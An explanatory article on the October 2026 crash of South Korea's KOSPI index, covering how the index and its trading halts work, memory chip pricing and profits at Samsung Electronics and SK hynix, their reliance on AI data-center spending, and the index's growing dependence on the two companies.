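# The KOSPI crash of October 2026 and South Korea's exposure to AI spending

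## The KOSPI, its two largest companies and the rules that halt trading

The KOSPI crash of October 2026 was a steep fall in South Korean share prices, in which two memory chip makers, Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, pulled the market down. On Thursday 15 October the KOSPI, the country's main share index, dropped more than 8% during trading and closed 7.57% lower, at 5,554.22. Samsung Electronics lost 9.48% and SK hynix 11.06%, according to the Korea Times report *Black Thursday* (Lee, 2026), which attributed the selling to doubts about AI spending and fears of higher US interest rates. Prices recovered a little on Friday, but the index ended the week down 14.46%, which 金融界's *韩股本周累跌14.46%，创2008年10月以来最大周跌幅* (2026) reported as its largest weekly fall since October 2008. That record applies only to calendar weeks, because the KOSPI had lost 17.2% in three sessions at the end of July, as *14.5%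 폭락한 코스피, 회복은?* (김, 2026) noted.

### How the index works

The KOSPI covers the main board of the Korea Exchange, where the country's large companies trade. Smaller companies, many of them in technology, trade on a second board, the Kosdaq, which has its own index. The Korea Exchange's *What is KOSPI Market?* gives the basis of the main index: market capitalization, meaning the price of a share times the number of shares, with a starting value of 100 on 4 January 1980. As a formula:

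index = 100 × (current market value ÷ base market value)

A close of 5,554 therefore puts the index at about 55 times its base. The market's total value has grown by more than that, because the exchange adjusts the base whenever a company lists or issues new shares, so that new shares alone don't move the index.

South Korea's earlier index, which started from January 1975, weighted companies by share price, as the Dow Jones does. The Korea Exchange replaced it with the KOSPI in 1983. On 15 October one SK hynix share cost 1.262 million won and one Samsung Electronics share 210,000 won, so under the old method SK hynix would have had six times the weight of Samsung Electronics, whatever the two companies were worth.

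The KOSPI is weighted by market value. A company's weight is its fraction of the index's total market value at the previous close. If the number of shares stays constant over the day, each company contributes its weight multiplied by the percentage change in its share price, and the sum of these contributions is the percentage change in the index.

In a market with two companies, A is worth 60 trillion won and B is worth 40 trillion. If A falls 10% and B rises 5%, A contributes 0.6 × −10%, or −6%, and B contributes 0.4 × 5%, or +2%, so the index falls 4%. The total market value also falls 4%, from 100 trillion won to 96 trillion, with A now worth 54 trillion and B 42 trillion.

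The weights have also changed, with A now making up about 56% of the market, down from 60%. When a share rises faster than the rest, its weight grows instead, and its next move has a larger effect on the index. An index of this kind can come to depend on a few companies without anyone at the exchange deciding that it should.

The number of shares that rise or fall does not matter either. Several large drug companies gained on 15 October, including Samsung Biologics, which rose 5.5% (윤, 2026, *코스피·코스닥 7% 폭락 마감⋯증시 동반 '패닉'*). They were too small a part of the total to make much difference.

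Samsung Electronics and SK hynix together still accounted for about 46% of the KOSPI's market value on 6 November 2026, after a month of heavy losses, according to 파이낸셜뉴스's *66개종목 연중 최저가·코스피 이틀간 11% 폭락…숫자로 본 증시급락(종합)* (2026). At that weight, a 10% fall in both lowers the index by 4.6% even if no other share price changes. If the rest of the market also falls by an average of 6.3%, the index falls by 8%, the point at which the exchange halts trading.

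Two details complicate the sum slightly. The KOSPI has excluded preferred shares since June 2002, according to Smartkarma's *Korea Stock Exchange Kospi Index*, so Samsung Electronics' large class of preferred shares, which mostly carry no vote and trade at their own price, does not affect the index. SK hynix's largest shareholder, SK Square, is also a listed company and owns about a fifth of the chipmaker's shares. SK Square tends to fall when SK hynix does (it lost 10.21% on 15 October), so part of SK hynix's value in effect counts twice.

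### Samsung Electronics and SK hynix

Samsung Electronics is the larger and more varied of the two companies. It has been the world's biggest maker of memory chips for most of the time since the early 1990s, but it also sells Galaxy phones, televisions and home appliances, makes display panels through a subsidiary, and manufactures processors that other companies design. In principle those businesses make it less vulnerable when memory prices fall, but its shares still fell almost as far as its rival's on 15 October.

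SK hynix makes almost only memory chips. It began as the electronics arm of the Hyundai group, and SK, another of South Korea's family-controlled conglomerates, took control in 2012. In 2025 it was the leading supplier of the memory used in AI processors, so it benefited more directly from AI spending than Samsung Electronics did, but it had fewer other sources of income if that spending slowed.

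Their products come in a few main types.

DRAM is the fast working memory of computers and servers, where a processor keeps the data it is using. It stores each bit as an electric charge that leaks away, so the chip has to renew the charges many times a second and loses its contents when the power goes off.

NAND is the flash memory used in phones, memory cards and the solid-state drives of data centers. It keeps data without power and costs much less per bit than DRAM, but it is far slower.

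High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips linked by thousands of vertical connections and mounted beside an AI processor. Data moves between the two many times faster than with ordinary DRAM. This speed matters because a large AI model has to read billions of stored numbers for each piece of text it produces.

The third large maker of DRAM is Micron, an American company based in Idaho. Micron and the two Korean companies together produced roughly nine-tenths of the world's DRAM in 2025 and were also the main producers of HBM. NAND has more competitors, including Kioxia of Japan and the American company SanDisk.

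### Foreign, institutional and retail investors

Korean market reports divide each day's trading among three groups. Foreign investors are mostly overseas funds and banks. Institutions are domestic brokers, insurers, fund managers, banks and pension funds. Retail investors are individuals trading with their own money. The exchange also publishes the pension funds' trades separately, and Lee (2026) used those figures in *KOSPI's biggest October rout problem* to compare the funds' buying with foreign selling.

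The reports give a net figure for each group, which is its purchases minus its sales. On 15 October foreign investors sold a net 3.62 trillion won of shares on the main board, while institutions bought a net 1.69 trillion and retail investors a net 1.29 trillion. Every sale has a buyer, so the net figures for the whole market must add up to zero. The remaining 0.64 trillion won or so of net buying came from smaller categories that news reports usually leave out, chiefly companies outside the financial sector. That category includes companies buying back their own shares.

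The gap also appears on days when the index rises. When the KOSPI gained 3.29% on 21 October, foreign investors bought a net 660 billion won while individuals sold 1.13 trillion and institutions 72 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Seoul stocks rebound over 3% on eased AI spending woes* (2026). Other buyers must have taken the remaining 540 billion won or so. The figures for the three published groups are therefore a good but incomplete guide to who was selling to whom.

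Net selling is also a poor measure of how much market value a fall wipes out. According to Lee, the main board lost nearly 400 trillion won of market value on 15 October, about 110 times the net foreign selling. The latest trade sets the price used to value every share in a company, including the great majority that did not change hands. A modest amount of selling can therefore sharply lower the value of the whole market if the remaining buyers offer much lower prices.

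### The sidecar

The Korea Exchange has two ways to interrupt trading when prices move violently. The milder and far more common one is the sidecar, which suspends only program trading, meaning orders that computers send for many shares at once. In its Kosdaq rules, the exchange divides program trading into index arbitrage and any trade in which the same person deals in ten or more of the index's companies at the same time.

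A sidecar delays the bulk share sales that index arbitrage can set off when futures fall. Futures on the KOSPI 200, an index of 200 leading main-board companies, let investors bet on the market or protect themselves against a fall without trading the shares. In a panic, the futures often drop first. Once they are cheap relative to the shares, arbitrage traders buy the futures and sell the shares in bulk, which spreads the fall to the stock market within seconds.

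On the main board, a sidecar takes effect when the previous day's most heavily traded KOSPI 200 futures contract rises or falls at least 5% and stays there for one minute. The exchange then suspends program sell orders after a fall, or program buy orders after a rise, for five minutes. Other trading continues. The Korean news site DigitalToday adds that a sidecar can take effect only once a day, and never in the first five minutes of the session or the last 40. The restriction on the first five minutes mattered on 15 October, when the KOSPI opened 5.59% lower at 9:00 and the sidecar took effect at 9:07.

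A Kosdaq sidecar requires Kosdaq 150 futures to move at least 6% and the Kosdaq 150 index to move at least 3%, both for one minute. Program orders caught by the pause go back into the queue when it ends, so a sidecar delays the selling without canceling it.

The big chipmakers also have a large influence on whether the sidecar is triggered, because they are members of the KOSPI 200. The Korea Exchange introduced a 30% cap on a single company's weight in that index in June 2019 and abolished it in April 2020.

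### The circuit breaker

A circuit breaker stops everything. It works only on the way down, and the exchange measures the fall from the previous day's close of the KOSPI itself, where the sidecar depends on futures. The Korea Exchange's *Circuit Breakers in stock market* sets out three levels:

| Level | Condition, for one minute | Effect | Last 40 minutes of the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | KOSPI down 8% | 20-minute halt | Does not apply |
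| 2 | KOSPI down 15%, and 1% below the point where level 1 took effect | 20-minute halt | Does not apply |
| 3 | KOSPI down 20%, and 1% below the point where level 2 took effect | Trading ends for the day | Applies |

Each level can take effect once a day, and the halt also covers futures and options linked to the shares. Investors can't enter new orders at any level, and they can cancel existing ones only during the first two.

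Continuous trading resumes about half an hour after the market stops, because the 20-minute halt is followed by an auction. The Korea Exchange collects orders for ten minutes and then matches them at a single price. Its Kosdaq rules, which use the same three thresholds, provide for this auction, and the main board holds one too.

The KOSPI closed at 6,008.81 on 14 October, which put the level-one threshold for the next day at about 5,528. The exchange halted the main board at 12:38 p.m. on 15 October with the index at 5,528.05, according to *韩国股市暴跌 年内第十次触发熔断机制* (陈 and 孙, 2026). Level two would have required a further 7.6% fall, to about 5,107, and level three a fall to about 4,807.

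The extra 1% condition made no difference that day. It matters when prices fall so fast that the first halt comes late. If the index were already down 15% when level one took effect, then without the condition, level two could take effect almost as soon as trading resumed, even if prices had not fallen further.

Individual shares have a separate limit and may not rise or fall more than 30% in a day. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix together make up 46% of the KOSPI, so they alone could lower the index by at most 13.8% in a day. That is enough to trigger a level-one halt but not a level-two halt.

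The exchange designed both mechanisms for rare emergencies, but in 2026 they became routine. The halt on 15 October was the year's tenth circuit breaker. The main board had only three sidecars in 2025. By 25 November 2026 it had had 62 for the year, compared with 60 in the previous 24 years combined, according to 이데일리's *하루 만에 4700선 밀린 코스피…올해 사이드카, 24년치 넘었다* (2026). Sidecars are limited to one a day, so they occurred on more than a quarter of the year's trading days up to that date.

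## Why memory makers' profits depend on AI spending

SK hynix lost 9.1 trillion won in 2023. Samsung Electronics stayed in profit that year, but its chip division lost more than 4 trillion won in the second quarter alone, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Q2 Operating Profit 668.5 Billion KRW*. Three years later, in the second quarter of 2026, the two companies made a combined operating profit of 150 trillion won. (Operating profit is what a company earns from its ordinary business, before interest, tax and gains on investments.)

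Most of that change came from prices. SK hynix's *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale in the United States, lists the approximate change in price and sales volume for every quarter. Compounded from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, those changes amount to a rise of about 70% in the company's DRAM volume and a roughly fivefold rise in its average price per bit. Part of the price rise reflects a shift toward expensive HBM, but ordinary memory also became far more expensive, mainly because of demand from AI data centers.

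### A standard product with high fixed costs

Memory is close to a standard product. The industry agrees on a specification for each generation, such as DDR5, the main type of DRAM in current PCs and servers, so one maker's module will usually work in place of another's. Buyers can therefore choose largely on price, and no maker can charge much more than its rivals for long.

The supply of memory chips responds slowly to demand. SK hynix began building its first factory at Yongin, south of Seoul, in February 2025 and expects to open the first cleanroom, a dust-free production hall, in early 2027. It must then install machines, some of which take more than a year to arrive when demand is high. A company that decides to expand during a shortage gets the extra chips two or three years later, when the shortage may be over. SK hynix acknowledges in its prospectus that new capacity across the industry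 has previously arrived just as demand weakened.

In the short run, demand doesn't respond much to price either. A company that has paid for a building, a power connection and processors will still buy memory for its servers when the price rises. Suppose buyers reduce their purchases by only 2% when the price rises 10%. If supply is 5% short of what they want, the price has to rise by about 25% to reduce demand to match supply. A 5% surplus lowers the price by a similar amount.

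Costs, meanwhile, stay much the same whatever the price. Take an illustrative memory maker with revenue of 100 and fixed costs of 40, so that its profit is 60. If the price falls 30% and the company sells as many chips as before, revenue drops to 70 and profit to 30. A 30% fall in price has halved the profit. When all costs are fixed and volume does not change, the rule is:

percentage change in profit = percentage change in price ÷ profit margin

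At a 60% operating margin, a 30% fall in prices would cut operating profit by 50% (30% ÷ 0.6). The effect is larger when the margin is thinner. SK hynix's operating margin was 41% in the second quarter of 2025, when a 30% price fall would have removed 73% of its operating profit. A year later its margin was 76%, and the same fall would remove 39%.

The company's accounts look much like the example:

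| SK hynix, trillion won | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 32.8 | 66.2 | 97.1 |
| Cost of sales | 33.3 | 34.4 | 38.5 |
| Operating profit | −7.7 | 23.5 | 47.2 |

Revenue almost tripled in two years, while the cost of making the chips rose 15%. Part of that 15% came from staff bonuses, which SK hynix pays out of its profits. These would shrink in a downturn, so real costs are slightly more flexible than in the example.

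The 2023 column shows the same mechanism in reverse. Demand for electronics was strong in 2021 and early 2022, then weakened, and memory prices started to fall in the third quarter of 2022. In the first quarter of 2023, SK hynix sold about 20% less DRAM than in the quarter before, at a price nearly 20% lower. It could not solve the problem by cutting spending, because a maker that stops investing in new technology falls behind its competitors. An earlier glut was worse. After DRAM prices collapsed in 2001, the company, then called Hynix, needed its creditors to cancel some of its debts and exchange others for shares.

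SK hynix cut its capital expenditure to 8.3 trillion won in 2023, during the slump. It spent 15.9 trillion in 2024 and 27.5 trillion in 2025, but factories take so long to build that much of this spending could not add to chip output until 2026 or later. The industry was therefore short of factory space when AI companies began ordering much more memory.

### How AI demand tightened supply

HBM takes up much more factory capacity than the same amount of ordinary DRAM. At the Hot Chips conference in 2026, Micron said that HBM3E, the generation before the current HBM4, needs about three times as much silicon as DDR5 for the same amount of memory (ServeTheHome, *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026*, 2026). The difference comes from the design of the chips, their packaging and the difficulty of manufacturing them.

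If a factory that could make 100 units of ordinary DRAM (DDR5) moved 30% of its silicon wafers to HBM, it would make 70 units of DDR5 and only 10 of HBM. Its total memory output would fall by 20% even with every machine running, and PC and server makers would have 30% less DDR5 to buy.

HBM's share of DRAM production capacity is less certain. The research company Gartner, whose figures SK hynix cites, put 2025 sales at $33 billion for HBM and $143 billion for all DRAM, and HBM's price per gigabyte at more than five times that of ordinary DRAM. That implies HBM made up at most about 6% of the gigabytes sold, and at three times the silicon per gigabyte, it would have used about 15% of the wafers. *Five Fun HBM Facts*, from the consultant's newsletter mkwsemiconductors, puts HBM at 11% of gigabytes, which would mean a little over a quarter of the wafers. Even the lower estimate is a large share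 to take out of a market in which a shortage of a few percent can move prices sharply.

AI servers also need a lot of ordinary memory, both DRAM for the central processor that schedules the work and NAND drives for storage. AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, have increased the load on the central processor and therefore the demand for server DRAM. According to Gartner, data centers and other enterprise buyers accounted for 26.5% of the memory market in 2020 and 43.1% in 2025, and their share will reach 51.9% in 2027.

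Makers moved capacity to meet that demand. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research company whose price surveys the industry follows closely, reported that DRAM suppliers were reallocating production to HBM and server memory, which left less for PCs and phones (*AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26*, March 2026).

SK hynix earned 56.4% of worldwide HBM revenue in the first quarter of 2026, but 29.1% of all DRAM revenue, according to the research company IDC. Samsung Electronics had been slow to catch up in HBM. Its operating profit fell 55% in the year to the second quarter of 2025, which Asia Business Daily attributed to its weakness in HBM and to losses of more than 2 trillion won in contract manufacturing. Samsung could still profit from demand for HBM, because every wafer that any maker moved to HBM made ordinary DRAM scarcer, and Samsung had plenty of ordinary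 DRAM to sell.

Ordinary memory even became more profitable than HBM. In October 2025, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) predicted that DDR5 would overtake HBM3E in profitability during 2026. Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms* (2026) reported that this had happened by the second quarter, because makers had agreed HBM prices for the whole year and could not raise them as the market rose. Much of the 2026 profit therefore came from the most interchangeable products, whose prices fall fastest when a shortage ends.

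### Contract prices and profits up to the summer of 2026

Large buyers mostly pay contract prices, which they agree with the makers for a set period, typically a quarter. TrendForce projected that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise 10–15% in the third quarter of 2025, according to I-Connect007's *Transition Between DRAM Generations Drives Diverging 3Q25 Price Trends* (2025). TrendForce raised its forecast for the fourth quarter from 8–13% to 18–23%, but that was soon out of date too. Contract prices rose by a record 90–95% in the first quarter of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *DRAM prices predicted to jump 63% in Q2, NAND up to 75%* (2026) reported TrendForce's forecast that they would rise a further 58–63% in the second.

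| Change on previous quarter | Ordinary DRAM contract price (TrendForce) | SK hynix average DRAM price | SK hynix average NAND price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | +10–15% (forecast) | about +5% | low teens |
| Q4 2025 | +18–23% (forecast) | mid-20s | low 30s |
| Q1 2026 | +90–95% | mid-60s | mid-70s |
| Q2 2026 | +58–63% (forecast) | +30% | mid-50s |

SK hynix's average DRAM price rose more slowly than TrendForce's figures, at least partly because the average includes HBM sold at annual prices. The company also limited price increases for customers with long-term contracts. Samsung, too, raised its average DRAM contract prices by only about 30% in the second quarter, according to Money Today (2026). Even so, SK hynix's average DRAM price in the second quarter of 2026 was about 2.7 times its level three quarters earlier.

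SK hynix reported a profit of 9.2 trillion won for the second quarter of 2025, then a record (SK hynix, 2025). Its profit rose to 37.6 trillion won in the first quarter of 2026 (SK hynix, 2026) and 60.5 trillion in the second (StorageNewsletter, *SK hynix*, 2026). Samsung Electronics reported a profit of 4.7 trillion won for the second quarter of 2025, after write-downs of its memory inventory and costs from export restrictions on China (LEDinside, *Samsung Electronics Announces Second Quarter 2025 Results*, 2025). A year later it reported 89.5 trillion (Samsung Electronics, 2026).

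| Trillion won | Samsung revenue | Samsung operating profit | Margin | SK hynix revenue | SK hynix operating profit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 79.1 | 6.7 | 8% | 17.6 | 7.4 | 42% |
| Q2 2025 | 74.6 | 4.7 | 6% | 22.2 | 9.2 | 41% |
| Q3 2025 | 86.1 | 12.2 | 14% | 24.4 | 11.4 | 47% |
| Q4 2025 | 93.8 | 20.1 | 21% | 32.8 | 19.2 | 58% |
| Q1 2026 | about 134 | about 57 | 43% | 52.6 | 37.6 | 72% |
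| Q2 2026 | 171.5 | 89.5 | 52% | 79.3 | 60.5 | 76% |

The approximate Samsung figures for the first quarter of 2026 follow from the growth rates in Morningstar's *Samsung Electronics* (2026). Net profit is a poor guide for this period because it includes investment gains. For example, SK hynix's net profit in the second quarter of 2026 was larger than its revenue.

Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, SK hynix's revenue grew by 57 trillion won and its operating profit by 51 trillion, so about 90% of the additional revenue became profit. Its margin was higher than those of Nvidia (65.6%) and TSMC (60.3%), the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, according to Edaily.

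In the summer of 2026, Samsung's profits depended on memory almost as much as SK hynix's did. The chip division earned 89.2 trillion won of the group's 89.5 trillion won profit in the second quarter. The phone and network businesses lost 0.7 trillion won, partly because they had to pay more for components, including memory. Cheaper memory would help Samsung sell phones at a profit again, but that gain would be tiny compared with the drop in chip profits.

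The results for the third quarter of 2025 also give a rough idea of how far profits could fall without a slump like that of 2023. If prices returned to their autumn 2025 level and SK hynix sold about as many chips as in mid-2026, its quarterly profit would be around 11 trillion won. That would have been a record as recently as the summer of 2025, but it is more than 80% below the peak.

Price growth was already slowing by July. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) forecast rises of 13–18% for ordinary DRAM and 10–15% for NAND in the third quarter, and found that PC and phone makers were reaching the limit of what they could afford. SK hynix's second-quarter profit was about 5% below analysts' forecasts. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's shares fell more than 9% on the day it announced the profit, which was the highest in its history.

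### From borrowed money to memory orders

The money behind these profits comes largely from companies that build data centers. The biggest are cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which have large profits of their own to spend. Smaller AI cloud companies, such as CoreWeave, buy processors with borrowed money and rent out the computing power. Both spend because they expect AI services to eventually earn enough to cover the cost.

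A large part of the spending goes to Nvidia, the leading designer of AI processors. Nvidia buys HBM from the memory makers for every processor it sells, and the amount per processor is rising. The research company SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to account for most HBM demand in 2027, with its upcoming Rubin Ultra processor carrying a terabyte. Broadcom, which helps Google and Meta design their own AI chips, accounts for the next-largest share. Amazon buys HBM for its own processors directly from the makers, and cloud companies also order server DRAM and solid-state drives, so cuts to their budgets can directly reduce Korean memory makers' sales, as well as through Nvidia.

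SK hynix's accounts show its growing reliance on these customers. Its American sales offices brought in 47% of revenue in 2023 and 69% in 2025, when a single customer accounted for almost 24% of the total.

AI spending is probably most vulnerable in its reliance on borrowing. Choi Ji-won's Korea Herald article *AI trust crisis exposes cracks in Korea's stock market* (2026) describes how Nvidia had invested in some of its customers and guaranteed part of their financing, so some demand for its processors depended on its own support. Lenders were meanwhile becoming wary of CoreWeave, and in October 2026 the yield on its bonds rose above 15%. At 15%, a company pays $150 million a year in interest on every billion dollars it borrows, on top of the cost of electricity and replacement processors. If it cannot borrow on better terms, it orders fewer processors, and Nvidia then needs less HBM.

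Memory orders can stall even if AI use keeps growing. Owners buy most of a data center's memory once, when they install the servers. If cloud companies spend as much next year as this year, they add the same amount of computing power again but order no more memory than before, unless each server needs more. Memory makers that have built factories for rising orders then have surplus chips. More efficient software could also stall orders. SK hynix's prospectus mentions TurboQuant, a set of methods that Google presented in March 2026 for compressing the data AI models keep in memory.

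Changes in buyers' inventories make memory orders swing more widely. Suppose a cloud company installs one unit of memory a week, or 13 a quarter. During a shortage, it raises its reserve from six weeks' supply to twelve, so it orders 19 units that quarter. When it feels safe enough to return to six weeks, it orders 7 units that quarter. The memory maker's orders fall by 63%, although the customer installed 13 units in both quarters.

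Something like the first half of that example was under way in mid-2026. A shortage of central processors had delayed American cloud companies' servers, so the companies were accumulating DRAM, and they kept buying because they expected memory to be scarce in 2027, according to TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases; Server DRAM Contract Prices Expected to Rise* (2026). Buyers of mobile DRAM held 12 to 14 weeks of stock by August, according to TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26* (2026). Stockpiling's share of the record demand is hard to measure, because a buyer preparing for a real shortage places the same orders as one that is overreacting.

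If AI demand weakened, PC and phone makers would take back some of the memory capacity they had lost, but only at prices their customers would pay. Buyers were already resisting July 2026 prices.

### Have long-term contracts ended the cycle?

Many investors believed that this boom would not end like earlier ones, because customers had committed to buying memory for years ahead. By the end of July 2026, SK hynix had signed long-term agreements with about ten customers, including Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Money Today's *Secured five years of demand... SK Hynix signs long-term contracts* (2026). Purchase commitments and deposits back the five-year contracts, the company said on an earnings call covered in Money Today's *SK Hynix Secures Demand Visibility Through Five-Year Long-Term Supply Contract* (2026). Samsung had about 40% of its contract business under long-term agreements, according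 to a Korean report cited in TrendForce's *SK hynix Posts Record 2Q Results but Misses Estimates* (2026).

The largest deal was with Nvidia, which presented it as a way to secure a stable supply of memory. TrendForce reported that the deal could be worth up to $500 billion over several years. That equals about nine quarters of SK hynix's total revenue at the record pace of mid-2026.

Deposits are a real change because a customer that has paid in advance loses money if it cancels, and a maker that knows its future orders can plan its factories with less guesswork. TrendForce also expected the shortage to last. It forecast that the supply of server memory modules would grow by only 15–20% in 2027, much more slowly than shipments of the processors they are used with, and that server DRAM contract prices would keep rising until late that year.

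It is much less clear how far the contracts protect profits. In a prospectus filed on 6 July 2026, SK hynix told American investors that it typically settled quantities and prices with customers "at the time of purchase", and that key customers could reduce, delay or cancel orders. Companies write such warnings with lawsuits in mind, and some of the agreements may have been signed after the text was written. Still, SK hynix filed the prospectus only about three weeks before it presented its contracts as a source of stability.

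Price matters more here than quantity. In the example with revenue of 100, the maker sold the same number of chips after the price fell but lost half its profit. A contract that guarantees the quantity but lets the price follow the market would keep the factories busy without preventing that loss. To protect profit, the contract would need a minimum price that the customer keeps paying even when memory is cheaper elsewhere.

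There is good evidence that the agreements limit price increases. TrendForce found that they prevented suppliers from raising prices for several American cloud companies, and analysts blamed SK hynix's disappointing second quarter partly on its cautious pricing under long-term contracts. SK hynix published few details of the terms, so outsiders could not tell whether customers had accepted equally firm limits on price decreases. The $500 billion is also a maximum, but the minimum Nvidia has to buy is what matters in a downturn.

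Even a strict contract depends on the customer's ability to pay. Microsoft can honor a five-year commitment through a bad year, but an AI cloud company that needs new loans to finish its data centers might not be able to. The memory maker would then have to renegotiate the contract or sue a customer it hopes to keep.

The contracts may also help cause the next surplus, because memory makers could each be right about their own customers and still build too much capacity between them. With demand apparently assured, SK hynix planned to raise its capital expenditure from 30.2 trillion won in 2025 to the high 40 trillions in 2026, and aimed to double its wafer capacity within five years. Samsung and Micron were expanding too, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026), and the Chinese maker CXMT had raised 57.9 billion yuan on the Shanghai stock exchange in July.

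Morningstar analyst Yu rejected the idea that memory profits had become permanently higher and steadier, arguing in the firm's *Forget SpaceX—SK Hynix’s record US IPO tests the AI trade’s hottest corner* that the makers' pricing power depended entirely on the depth of the shortage. The evidence seems to favor Yu's view. The agreements probably make a sudden collapse in orders less likely, at least from the strongest customers, but a fall in prices could still remove most of the profit.

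### Why the shares looked cheap

Investors often judge a share by its forward price-to-earnings ratio, the share price divided by the profit per share that analysts forecast for the next year. By this kind of measure, the Korean chipmakers looked cheap. Analysts expected Samsung Electronics to earn 47,138 won per share in 2026, according to Kyal (2026), an analyst at S&P Global. Samsung's shares closed at 210,000 won on 15 October, about 4.5 times that profit. Companies with steady earnings usually trade at well over ten times profit.

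SK hynix looked cheap even before its shares fell. On 3 July, at 2.425 million won per share, the company was worth about 1,700 trillion won, or seven times its annualized operating profit for the second quarter of 2026. Operating profit is measured before tax, so this multiple is lower than a price-to-earnings ratio would be.

A low multiple makes sense if investors expect profits to fall. Suppose a memory maker will earn 60 a year for two years and 20 a year from then on, and that investors want a return of 10% a year. Money that arrives later is worth less to them today, so they divide each year's profit by 1.1 for every year they have to wait:

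value = 60/1.1 + 60/1.1² + (20/0.1)/1.1² ≈ 269

The last term is the combined value of all the later years. Dividing 269 by next year's profit of 60 gives a multiple of 4.5, the same as Samsung's on 15 October. Investors who pay that price are assuming that profit will fall by two-thirds. The shares are a bargain only if high profit lasts more than two years, or if profit later settles above 20.

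Such a price is also sensitive to news about the distant future, because more than 60% of the value comes from the years after the boom. If investors decide the boom will last one year instead of two and later profits will be 14 instead of 20, the value falls to about 182, a loss of 32%. The profit forecast for next year is still 60, so the multiple drops to 3 and the share looks cheaper.

Memory makers' shares can fall sharply while profits are setting records if investors expect those profits to decline. On 8 June 2026 the KOSPI lost 8.3%, partly because investors feared that chip earnings had peaked (Jun, 2026, *KOSPI plunges 8% on concerns over end of chip earnings cycle*). SK hynix's operating profit still rose by 61% that quarter. In 2023, by contrast, the company made no profit, but its shares rose by almost 90% because investors expected memory prices to recover.

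## How the KOSPI passed 9,000 and came to depend on two stocks

The KOSPI began 2025 at about 2,400. It gained 76% that year, its best year since 1999, according to Wealth Professional's *Fund managers are selling South Korea's winners because they won too big* (2026). It then doubled in the first half of 2026, reaching its record close of 9,114.55 on 22 June. By then Samsung Electronics and SK hynix made up well over half of the index.

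### The climb to the record

The dates below come from The Korea Times' *KOSPI tops another historic milestone 9,000 on chip rally* (2026).

| Level | Date reached | Rise from the level above | Days taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 20 June 2025 | | |
| 4,000 | 27 October 2025 | 33% | 129 |
| 5,000 | 22 January 2026 | 25% | 87 |
| 6,000 | 25 February 2026 | 20% | 34 |
| 8,000 | 26 May 2026 | 33% | 90 |
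| 9,000 | 18 June 2026 | 12.5% | 23 |

The index had been above 3,000 in 2021, but before this rally it had never reached 4,000. The rise accelerated, with the index taking 129 days to gain a third from 3,000 to 4,000 and 90 days to gain a third from 6,000 to 8,000. Counting in steps of 1,000 points exaggerates the acceleration, because each step is a smaller percentage rise than the last.

Some news reports give the KOSPI's peak as its intraday high of 9,385.59, reached on Friday 19 June, and others use its record close, on the following Monday. *KOSPI slips from record high amid US-Iran uncertainty* (Lee, 2026) reported that the index closed at 9,052.42 that Friday, after the White House postponed a trip by Vice President JD Vance for nuclear talks with Iran. The close on 15 October was 41% below the intraday high and 39% below the record close.

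SK hynix also overtook Samsung Electronics that Monday to become the most valuable company in the index, a position Samsung had held for more than 25 years. SK hynix's shares were worth 2,080 trillion won and Samsung's common shares 2,067 trillion (Jun, 2026, *SK hynix overtakes Samsung in market value amid AI-driven chip boom*). Samsung was still worth more if its preferred shares, valued at about 184 trillion won, were included.

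### Chip profits, company law and household money

Most of the rise followed forecasts of chip profits. Kiwoom Securities, a Korean broker, calculated that semiconductors accounted for about 97% of the increase in forecast operating profit for KOSPI companies between the start of 2026 and mid-June.

Analysts' profit forecasts rose sharply between January and June. In mid-January they expected KOSPI companies to make a combined net profit of 350 trillion won over the next 12 months, including 173 trillion from chips, according to Financial News (2026). On 22 June, Jun reported, SK hynix was trading at 6.6 times its forecast profit. That implies a forecast of about 315 trillion won for SK hynix alone, nearly as much as analysts had expected from all KOSPI companies five months earlier.

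In January the chip sector had traded at about eight times forecast profit. SK hynix's shares had risen more than 340% for the year without becoming expensive by this measure, because investors now expected much larger profits. Those expectations depended on memory prices staying high.

Changes to company law also helped share prices rise, especially outside the chip sector. Korean shares had long been cheap relative to the companies' assets. Investors call this the "Korea discount" and blame it partly on founding families who control large groups through small stakes and have little reason to reward other shareholders. President Lee Jae Myung, who took office in June 2025, had campaigned on raising the KOSPI to 5,000. On 3 July 2025 the National Assembly amended the Commercial Act so that directors owe a duty to shareholders as well as to the company.

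Korea Exchange's *월간 기업가치 제고 현황(`25.7월)* (2025) credited the amendment and other governance reforms with lifting the exchange's index of companies that treat shareholders well to a record that month. Under a program that began in 2024, before Lee's presidency, companies publish plans for raising their market value, for example through dividends or buybacks. The number of companies with such plans grew from 158 in July 2025 to 741 in June 2026.

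Shinhan Investment & Securities attributed 79% of the KOSPI's increase in market value in the first half of 2026 to semiconductors, according to Financial News' *KOSPI Has Jumped 87%* (2026). The index rose 101%, so companies outside the sector contributed about 21 percentage points of that gain. They made up about 62% of the market in January, which implies that they gained roughly a third on average.

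A gain of a third in six months is very good, and the reforms probably explain some of it. But part of it again came from the chip boom, since SK Square and Samsung Life Insurance rose with the value of the chip shares they own. The Kosdaq, whose companies are subject to the same Commercial Act, fell 1% over the same period. Better treatment of shareholders seems to have raised prices mainly where profits were also growing.

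Buying by Korean households let foreign investors sell enormous amounts of stock without bringing the market down, though it did not change what the companies earned.

### From a quarter of the index to 59%

In June 2025 the two chipmakers made up about a quarter of the KOSPI's market value. Their combined share peaked at 59% a year later, according to Choi. The figures in between come from Financial News (2026) for January and April, and from its *If You Exclude Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, It's a Bear Market* (2026) for June.

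| Date | Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, share of KOSPI market value |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | about 25% |
| Start of 2026 | 37% |
| 30 April 2026 | 43.1% |
| 1 June 2026 | 51.7% |
| 19 June 2026 | 54.6% |
| Peak | 59% |

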